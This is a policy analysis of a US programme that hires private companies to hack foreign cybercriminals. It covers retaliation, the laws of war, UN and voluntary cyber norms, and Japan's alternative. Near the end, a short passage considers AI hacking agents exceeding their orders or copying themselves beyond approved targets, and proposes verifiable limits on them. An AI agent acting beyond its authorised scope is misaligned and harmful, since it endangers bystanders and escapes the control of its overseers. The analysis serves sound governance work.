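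A foreign government can retaliate against a company without confronting the United States. Besides the sanctions and arrests that Deibert expects, it could ban the company's products. Steptoe warns that a firm attacking a state-linked gang could become the target of a state-backed hacking campaign. American companies outside the programme might suffer too, since a government or gang seeking revenge may choose the easiest target.

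The danger depends on the company. A small contractor with no foreign business has few assets for another country to seize, but an attacker who compromises a security company whose software runs on thousands of customers' networks could use that software to enter all of those networks.

Deibert also fears physical violence. He notes that Iran has hired criminal groups to assassinate dissidents abroad, and thinks governments could use similar methods against contractors' executives and employees. He cites no case of this happening to a hacking contractor, and regimes have reasons to target dissidents that don't apply to engineers. But a company that sends staff abroad would have to take the possibility seriously.

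### When a contractor becomes a military target

In peacetime, a government has no right to kill a foreign company's employees for hacking. In an armed conflict, however, civilians lose their protection from deliberate attack under the laws of war while they take a direct part in hostilities, and only for that time. A contractor who disables an air-defence radar just before a raid is very probably taking a direct part, but an engineer who trained a general AI model months earlier almost certainly is not.

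An enemy may lawfully attack buildings and equipment if they make an effective contribution to military action and destroying them would bring a definite military advantage. A contractor's servers could meet both conditions during an operation. So could the part of a commercial data centre running a military hacking agent, although the attacker would have to consider the expected harm to civilians, including those who rely on the centre's other customers.

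Gary Brown, the first senior legal counsel at US Cyber Command, told Breaking Defense that companies could become legitimate military targets if they conducted operations from their own infrastructure. He was discussing the Senate's pilot, whose contractors would work for Cyber Command and might already be inside an enemy's networks when a war began. The programme against criminals carries much less of this risk because disabling a scammer's server is not normally part of an armed conflict.

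A contractor who took part in hostilities would also have less legal protection after capture than a soldier, because soldiers are generally immune from prosecution for lawful acts of war and civilians are not. Most American privateers of 1812 were in a similar position.

In May 2019, Israel's military said it had stopped a cyberattack by Hamas and then bombed the building in Gaza where Hamas's hackers worked. Deibert cites the strike as proof that private contractors could face lethal retaliation. It does show that a state may respond to hacking with bombs, but the people in the building reportedly belonged to an armed group already at war with Israel, and Israel struck during several days of heavy rocket fire and air raids. The strike is therefore better evidence of what could happen to Cyber Command's contractors in a war than of how Russia would respond to an operation against a ransomware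 gang.

### Could private operations lower the stakes?

Supporters of delegation can argue that a company acting for the police looks less threatening than a military unit, because the target is a criminal, the stated purpose is to stop crime, and the rules forbid anything that amounts to a use of force. Kurt Sanger, the former Cyber Command lawyer, told Breaking Defense that contractors who gained access for Cyber Command would not be involved in anything traditionally considered provocative.

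Cyber operations can also give leaders an alternative to violence. Lonergan argues in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* that these operations can limit the risk of conflict as much as increase it. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes. Cyber Command reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead, and no war followed.

A private operation's effect on the risk of escalation depends on what the government would have done otherwise. If a company disables a gang's server so that Cyber Command does not have to, labelling the operation as police work may well lower the risk. If the government would have done nothing, the operation adds a new risk. Many operations will probably add risk in this way, because the programme is meant to carry out more of them than the government could manage alone.

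Calling an operation private or law enforcement also works only if the other government believes it. Washington treats Chinese companies that hack for the state as part of the state's own campaign, and it can hardly expect Beijing or Moscow to be more trusting. The memorandum requires complete government control, which weakens the claim that an operation is private. The claim that it is law enforcement is stronger, because officials can point to the victims and the crimes.

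Even a government that doubts the label may find it useful, because it could avoid a confrontation by publicly accepting that the Americans were only pursuing criminals. Sukin and Hedgecock cite research showing that states often choose responses that save face and calm the situation after a cyberattack, even when they are confident who did it. If the cadets' answers are a good guide, the programme is more likely to bring frequent, limited retaliation than a war, and companies would bear much of that retaliation.

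The United States could make its explanation easier to believe by contacting the affected government soon after an operation, naming the gang and offering evidence of its crimes. This would give up some secrecy, and a corrupt official could warn the gang. For a server in a friendly country, such as the one the hospital shares, the chance to discover a mistake early would usually outweigh these drawbacks.

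## International norms: what other states may copy

The United States gave other governments a model and an argument for hiring hackers when it published its memorandum. Critics fear that this will weaken the international rules on hacking. Those rules restrict private hacking less than the critics sometimes suggest, so the damage depends largely on how the United States runs its programme and how openly it accounts for its mistakes.

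### Law, norms and practice

States make international law by signing treaties or through custom, which arises when they generally act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. A voluntary norm is a political promise. A state that breaks one can expect criticism, but does not owe anyone compensation for that alone. Practice is what states do. Most spy on each other, for example, but few claim a legal right to.

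States can weaken a norm by violating it, though secret violations often leave it intact. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it breaks the rule and then claims an exception. Denials have a similar effect, since a government that lies about hiring hackers evidently expects the truth to harm it. A norm is in more danger when a state breaks it openly, calls this legitimate, and no other state objects. A small public programme could therefore harm a norm more than a large secret one.

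### What states agreed at the United Nations

In a report published by the United Nations (2015), experts from 20 states, including the United States, China, Russia and Israel, recommended 11 voluntary norms for the use of information and communications technologies. They also set out how they thought existing law applied, writing that states "must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts".

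That sentence allows states to hire hackers, as long as the hackers do only what the state itself could lawfully do. The experts did not define "proxy", but comments on an earlier UN draft, kept on the Cyber Policy Portal, proposed that the term cover any non-state actor acting on a state's instructions or under its direction and control. A company participating in the American programme would fit that definition, so whether the United States had broken the rule would depend on whether each operation was lawful.

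The General Assembly called on all members by consensus to be guided by the report, but it is not a treaty. Its sentence on proxies describes law that binds states regardless, while the norms around that sentence are voluntary. *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that diplomats still confuse voluntary expectations with mandatory rules.

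Under one of the voluntary norms, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts. In 2021 a second United Nations expert report explained what this involves. A state that learns of such an act should take reasonable steps to stop it, but it is not expected to monitor everything on its networks. If it lacks the skills, it can ask another state or a private company for help, and the helper must not use the opportunity to hack the state it is helping. The victim's government should notify the state where the activity comes from.

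Under this procedure, Washington would tell the third country in the hospital case about the ransomware group's server and offer help. The published part of the American memorandum does not require such a notice. Skipping it would not clearly breach the norm, however, because the norm concerns internationally wrongful acts, and a criminal gang acting for its own profit does not usually commit one. A separate norm covers crime, but it recommends only that states "consider how best to cooperate".

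The United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025) is the final report of a working group open to all UN members. It reaffirmed the earlier reports but did not repeat the sentence on proxies. States worried about the growing market for commercial hacking tools, though they insisted that such tools can have lawful uses and that controls should not cut off developing countries. They noted that language models had made malicious hacking easier and did not discuss who is accountable for an AI agent that exceeds its orders.

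The working group also agreed to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, calls it the first permanent UN body for international cyber security. The forum meets for two weeks a year, one for a plenary and one for smaller thematic groups. Its first substantive session ran from 20 to 24 July 2026. It works by consensus, so any member, including the United States and Russia, can block a new rule.

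### Texts outside the UN process

Governments, companies and the Red Cross have produced other texts that bear on private hacking. None is a treaty.

| Text | What it asks | Who has accepted it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreux Document (2008) | Choose private military companies carefully, supervise them and hold them to account | Nearly 60 states, including the United States and China but not Russia | Restates binding law and adds voluntary good practices |
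| Paris Call (2018) | Prevent private hack-back | About 80 states, including the United States since 2021, and many companies; not China or Russia | Voluntary |
| Red Cross rules (2023) | Civilian hackers should obey the laws of war, and states should restrain them | Open to anyone; no formal signature | Restates binding law that applies only in armed conflict |
| Pall Mall code (2025) | Control the sale and use of commercial hacking tools and services | About two dozen states, mostly European | Voluntary |

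The eighth principle of the Paris Call, which France launched, is that supporters should stop companies from hacking back for their own purposes or those of other private parties. A law like Tom Graves's hack-back bill would contradict this principle, but the American programme does not, because its companies act for the government. That distinction would be less clear if private victims could pay for operations, so the departments should forbid such payments.

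Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led the work on the Montreux Document, which was written with armed guards and similar contractors in mind. It covers armed conflict, though its drafters thought it could be instructive elsewhere. Under the document, a state that hires a military company keeps its own legal obligations and should consider the company's past conduct and training before signing a contract. The memorandum sets comparable standards for companies entering the American programme. Montreux also recommends that states provide for civil liability when contractors do wrong. The American programme is much weaker on this point because the memorandum gives an injured foreign bystander no new legal claim.

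Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 after years of spyware abuses. The states that support its 2025 code pledge to regulate the trade in hacking tools, oversee their own use of them, and favour responsible suppliers when they buy. Israel, where the spyware maker NSO Group is based, was not among them. The organisers also planned commitments for the companies. Because the process covers hacking services as well as software, it is the closest starting point for a standard for companies that run cyber operations.

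Two Red Cross advisers wrote the organisation's rules for hackers in response to the volunteers who joined the cyber conflict over Ukraine. The rules prohibit attacking civilian objects, interfering with hospitals, and using malware that spreads automatically and damages both military and civilian systems. They also restate states' existing responsibility for civilians who hack on their instructions. The rules therefore matter more for the Senate's pilot than for the programme against criminals.

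### Does the American programme break a norm?

Deibert argues that the United States would set a dangerous precedent by authorising companies to conduct offensive operations. His argument holds only if a norm against such delegation exists, the American programme breaks or blurs it, and other states will act differently as a result.

None of these texts bans states from hiring companies to hack. Deibert relies on a broader understanding that only states may wage war and that they answer for how they do so. That is a serious objection to delegating military attacks to companies, but it is less relevant to the August programme, which excludes uses of force and is formally law enforcement.

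The European Union has come closest to claiming that a general norm exists. At the UN forum in July, three weeks before the memorandum, it called using and encouraging proxies irresponsible and contrary to UN norms. The *EU Statement* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), bases this on the norms about territory and critical infrastructure. The wording of those norms doesn't support such a wide reading, because they concern what an operation does and where it comes from, regardless of who carries it out.

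The EU's example was Russia, whose security services contract private companies for malware, technical infrastructure and research into software flaws. American agencies also buy flaws and malware from companies, so the EU presumably objected mainly to Russia targeting EU members and using contractors to hide its own role. The EU imposed sanctions on some of the people and firms involved. Estonia, supported by the other EU members, also objected to the Russian company Positive Technologies taking part in the UN forum.

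The American programme looks better than Russia's on deniability, because Washington has accepted in advance that the companies' operations are its own. But it has done so only for the programme as a whole. If an operation shuts down a hospital's systems and nobody tells the hospital which government was responsible, Washington can still avoid answering for it.

The programme is most likely to break a rule when it disables a server abroad without the host country's consent, which some states regard as a violation of sovereignty. In 2025 states agreed that hacking that falls short of a use of force can still be unlawful, depending on the circumstances. If an operation were unlawful, using a company to carry it out would also breach the rule on proxies. The host's consent would remove most of this risk. The 2021 UN report already describes a state asking a private company for help.

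Other norms could weaken indirectly. Gary Brown, the former Cyber Command lawyer, told Breaking Defense that the Senate's contractor pilot could "nibble away" at the protection of civilian infrastructure, which the United States has long promoted. Charlie Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, replied that the military would keep direct control of the pilot. Military control might prevent a contractor from choosing a bad target, but it would not stop an adversary from attacking the contractor's civilian network.

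UN norms also encourage people to report software flaws so that makers can fix them. A company that earns money by breaking into systems has a reason to keep the flaws secret. The US government has a process for weighing the value of a secret flaw against the public's interest in having it fixed, and Deibert doubts that it can work if contractors hold the flaws. The departments could require contractors, in every contract, to disclose flaws to that process. Even then, the programme would increase the number of firms with an interest in leaving flaws unfixed.

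### Would other states copy it?

Deibert expects American outsourcing to legitimise similar arrangements elsewhere. Governments that already hire companies to spy could easily ask them to commit sabotage as well. Others might hire companies to avoid falling behind, and the companies would advertise to both groups of governments. An American contract would also help a hacking firm win foreign customers.

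China, Russia and Iran used private actors for cyber operations without an American example to follow, as the records of i-Soon and the Iranian contractors show. At the UN in July, Pakistan said that states often relied on private proxy groups, criminal syndicates and spyware vendors, according to a UN transcript. The practice was evidently common enough to worry diplomats before Donald Trump signed anything on the subject.

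This reply is strong against the claim that the United States will cause its rivals to start delegating, but weaker for governments that have not decided yet. A country with few hackers of its own might previously have hesitated to hire a company for disruptive operations, and could now cite the United States as a precedent. No public evidence shows that any government has done this because of the memorandum, but four months is a short time for a government to write a policy and hire companies, and for their operations to be discovered.

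Rivals could also copy the American legal reasoning. Suppose China authorised its companies to disrupt foreign cybercriminals and, like the memorandum, exempted only foreign government bodies and groups wholly under their direction. An American firm that hacks for several customers, including the US government, would not be exempt because it would not be working wholly at a government's direction. Chinese companies could then target it if Beijing regarded its hacking as a crime. They could also target exiled dissidents if Chinese law treated their online activity as criminal.

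Washington would object that these people are not criminals, and it would often be right. But the memorandum contains no international test of who counts as a criminal. The objection would be more persuasive if the United States targeted only conduct that nearly every country treats as a crime, such as ransomware and fraud. CSIS proposes a "whitelist" of permitted targets to help companies avoid state-linked groups, along with a pilot limited to something like seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. A whitelist that allies could inspect would also make the programme harder to imitate in bad faith.

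### How other governments have reacted

Foreign governments seem to have said little in public about the memorandum. *US cyberattack push risks fueling 'privateer-style' cyber piracy* (2026), published in China's state-run Global Times two days after the signing, quoted Xiao Xinguang of the security company Antiy, who is not an official. He called the policy a plan to issue "cyber privateering licenses" and said American companies had long secretly supported US intelligence agencies. The article also quoted the New York Times as saying that the order would bring the United States closer to China and Russia, which have long used contract hackers. Xiao rejected the comparison and accused Washington of projecting its own methods onto China.

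On 27 August a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, denied a separate American accusation of state-sponsored hacking. According to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026), he called on both countries to uphold international rules in cyberspace. When European governments accused Russia in July, its foreign ministry similarly complained that the West had offered no concrete evidence, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД* (2026).

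Both governments deny the accusations instead of defending a right to use private hackers, which suggests that they still see some disadvantage in admitting it. The clearest sign that the American example had weakened the norm would be a change in their answer from "we do not do this" to "you do it too", a change Xiao had already partly made.

Russia may be more interested in how to treat foreign contractors than in copying the American way of hiring them. On 26 November its foreign ministry said that employees of foreign defence companies that take part in attacks on Russia are lawful military targets and could also face prosecution, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД назвал работников фирм, причастных к атакам на Россию, законными целями* (2026). The reported statement did not mention hacking, but Moscow could extend it to hackers, and a published list of companies that work for the US programme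 would make that easier.

### Japan keeps the hacking in public hands

Japan faced some of the same problems and chose differently. A law of May 2025 lets its police, and in the most serious cases its armed forces, enter and disable servers used for cyberattacks, including servers abroad. An independent commission must normally approve each operation beforehand, but in an emergency officials can act first and inform the commission afterwards. If the server is in another country, they must consult the foreign minister.

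Japanese companies that operate important infrastructure report attacks and can share data with the government, but they do not break into anyone's systems. Some American firms may prefer a similar supporting role, though in Japan no contractor works between the companies and the government.

Japan's approach leaves the argument over sovereignty open. Its government has said that necessity, a narrow exception in international law for grave and imminent danger, could justify some operations abroad. A Japanese police officer could also mistake a hospital's server for a gang's, but the hospital's government would have a simpler case than if a private company had made the mistake, because nobody could dispute that a police officer's official acts are attributable to the state. Japan's independent commission also has less reason than a programme director to approve an operation to make the programme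 look productive.

The disadvantage of public control is limited capacity. Japan has had to train and recruit people, and planned to expand its military cyber units to about 4,000. A smaller country may be unable to do that, although AI agents could help its officials as much as they help contractors. Public control is therefore a realistic alternative for a country willing to limit the number of its operations, but it would appeal less to one that wants thousands a year.

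### Could an open programme set a better standard?

Supporters of the American programme can argue that private hacking already happens, so a public example of how to supervise it is better than none. The memorandum's rules on approval, legal review and reporting are much stricter than anything i-Soon's clients apparently imposed. If allies adopted these rules and avoided companies that refused them, part of the market might improve.

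This is the best answer to the precedent argument, but so far it is only an intention. No operating procedures were public by early December, so other governments had none to copy. They could permit the use of companies, leave out the supervision, and still claim to follow the American model. The programme would become a useful standard if the US government published most of its procedures, reported how often companies exceeded their limits, and paid for the damage when they did.

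The United States has influenced the spyware market before. In 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from buying spyware linked to human rights abuses or security risks, and his administration built a coalition of more than two dozen countries around similar measures. Deibert fears that outsourcing cyber operations would undo this work, because spyware makers have the skills the government would be buying. The directors could reassure allies by applying the 2023 conditions to every participating company.

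### Rules that states could agree on

A complete ban would be the clearest rule. Deibert wants democracies to pass joint laws against private mercenary activity online. He also wants technology companies to refuse to attack networks, while continuing to close accounts and sue. Microsoft and other companies made a similar promise in the 2018 Cybersecurity Tech Accord, pledging not to help governments attack innocent people and businesses. That wording would still allow them to help attack criminals, so it would have to be stricter to serve as a ban.

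A worldwide ban looks unlikely. The UN's convention against mercenaries has been in force since 2001, but the United States, China and Russia have never joined it. Russia again pressed for binding agreements on information security at the July session, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association that took part in the preparations. Western governments would doubt that Moscow meant to restrain its own contractors. At the forum's organisational meeting, most states preferred to carry out existing norms before negotiating new agreements, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. A narrower ban might attract more support if it covered only disruption and destruction, leaving governments free to buy tools and access.

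A licensing standard would accept private hacking and try to exclude the worst companies. The Montreux Document led to a code of conduct for private security firms and an association that monitors its members, and some governments consider membership when they award contracts. The Pall Mall Process could lead to a similar system for hacking firms, requiring them to disclose their owners and clients to a regulator, keep complete records and carry insurance for harm to bystanders. Companies that sell to democracies would have a commercial reason to comply, but a firm like i-Soon, whose clients were all Chinese agencies, would not.

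States that use private hackers could also publicly accept responsibility, in advance, for everything those hackers do while carrying out an approved operation, including mistakes. Lawyers would then not have to argue over whether officials had effective control when a company exceeds its instructions. The United States should find this promise easy to make, because it already claims complete oversight in the memorandum. Russia and China would probably refuse to make it or lie, but if they made it, a false denial would break an explicit promise as well as a general rule.

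A government could keep that promise without revealing each operation in advance. The UN already runs a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents, launched in May 2024 and tested every six months. The hospital's government could use it to ask whether an American operation had caused the failure, and Washington could commit to answering truthfully within, say, two days. An honest answer would sometimes expose a secret operation, but it is reasonable to accept that when bystanders have lost a hospital's systems.

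Limits on AI agents are the hardest to check. An outsider who finds an intruder in a network may be unable to tell whether a person or a model chose its last command, so states could easily break a rule requiring human approval of every step without being noticed. Limits on what agents do would be easier to verify, because investigators can often reconstruct how far an intrusion spread. For example, states could agree not to release agents that copy themselves onto machines outside the approved target, and to keep agents away from hospitals and emergency services.

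The Global Mechanism's thematic groups are one place to start. The EU has suggested that they discuss ransomware attacks on health care at their December 2026 meetings. Governments could also agree there on how to protect hospitals from harm by companies pursuing the attackers.
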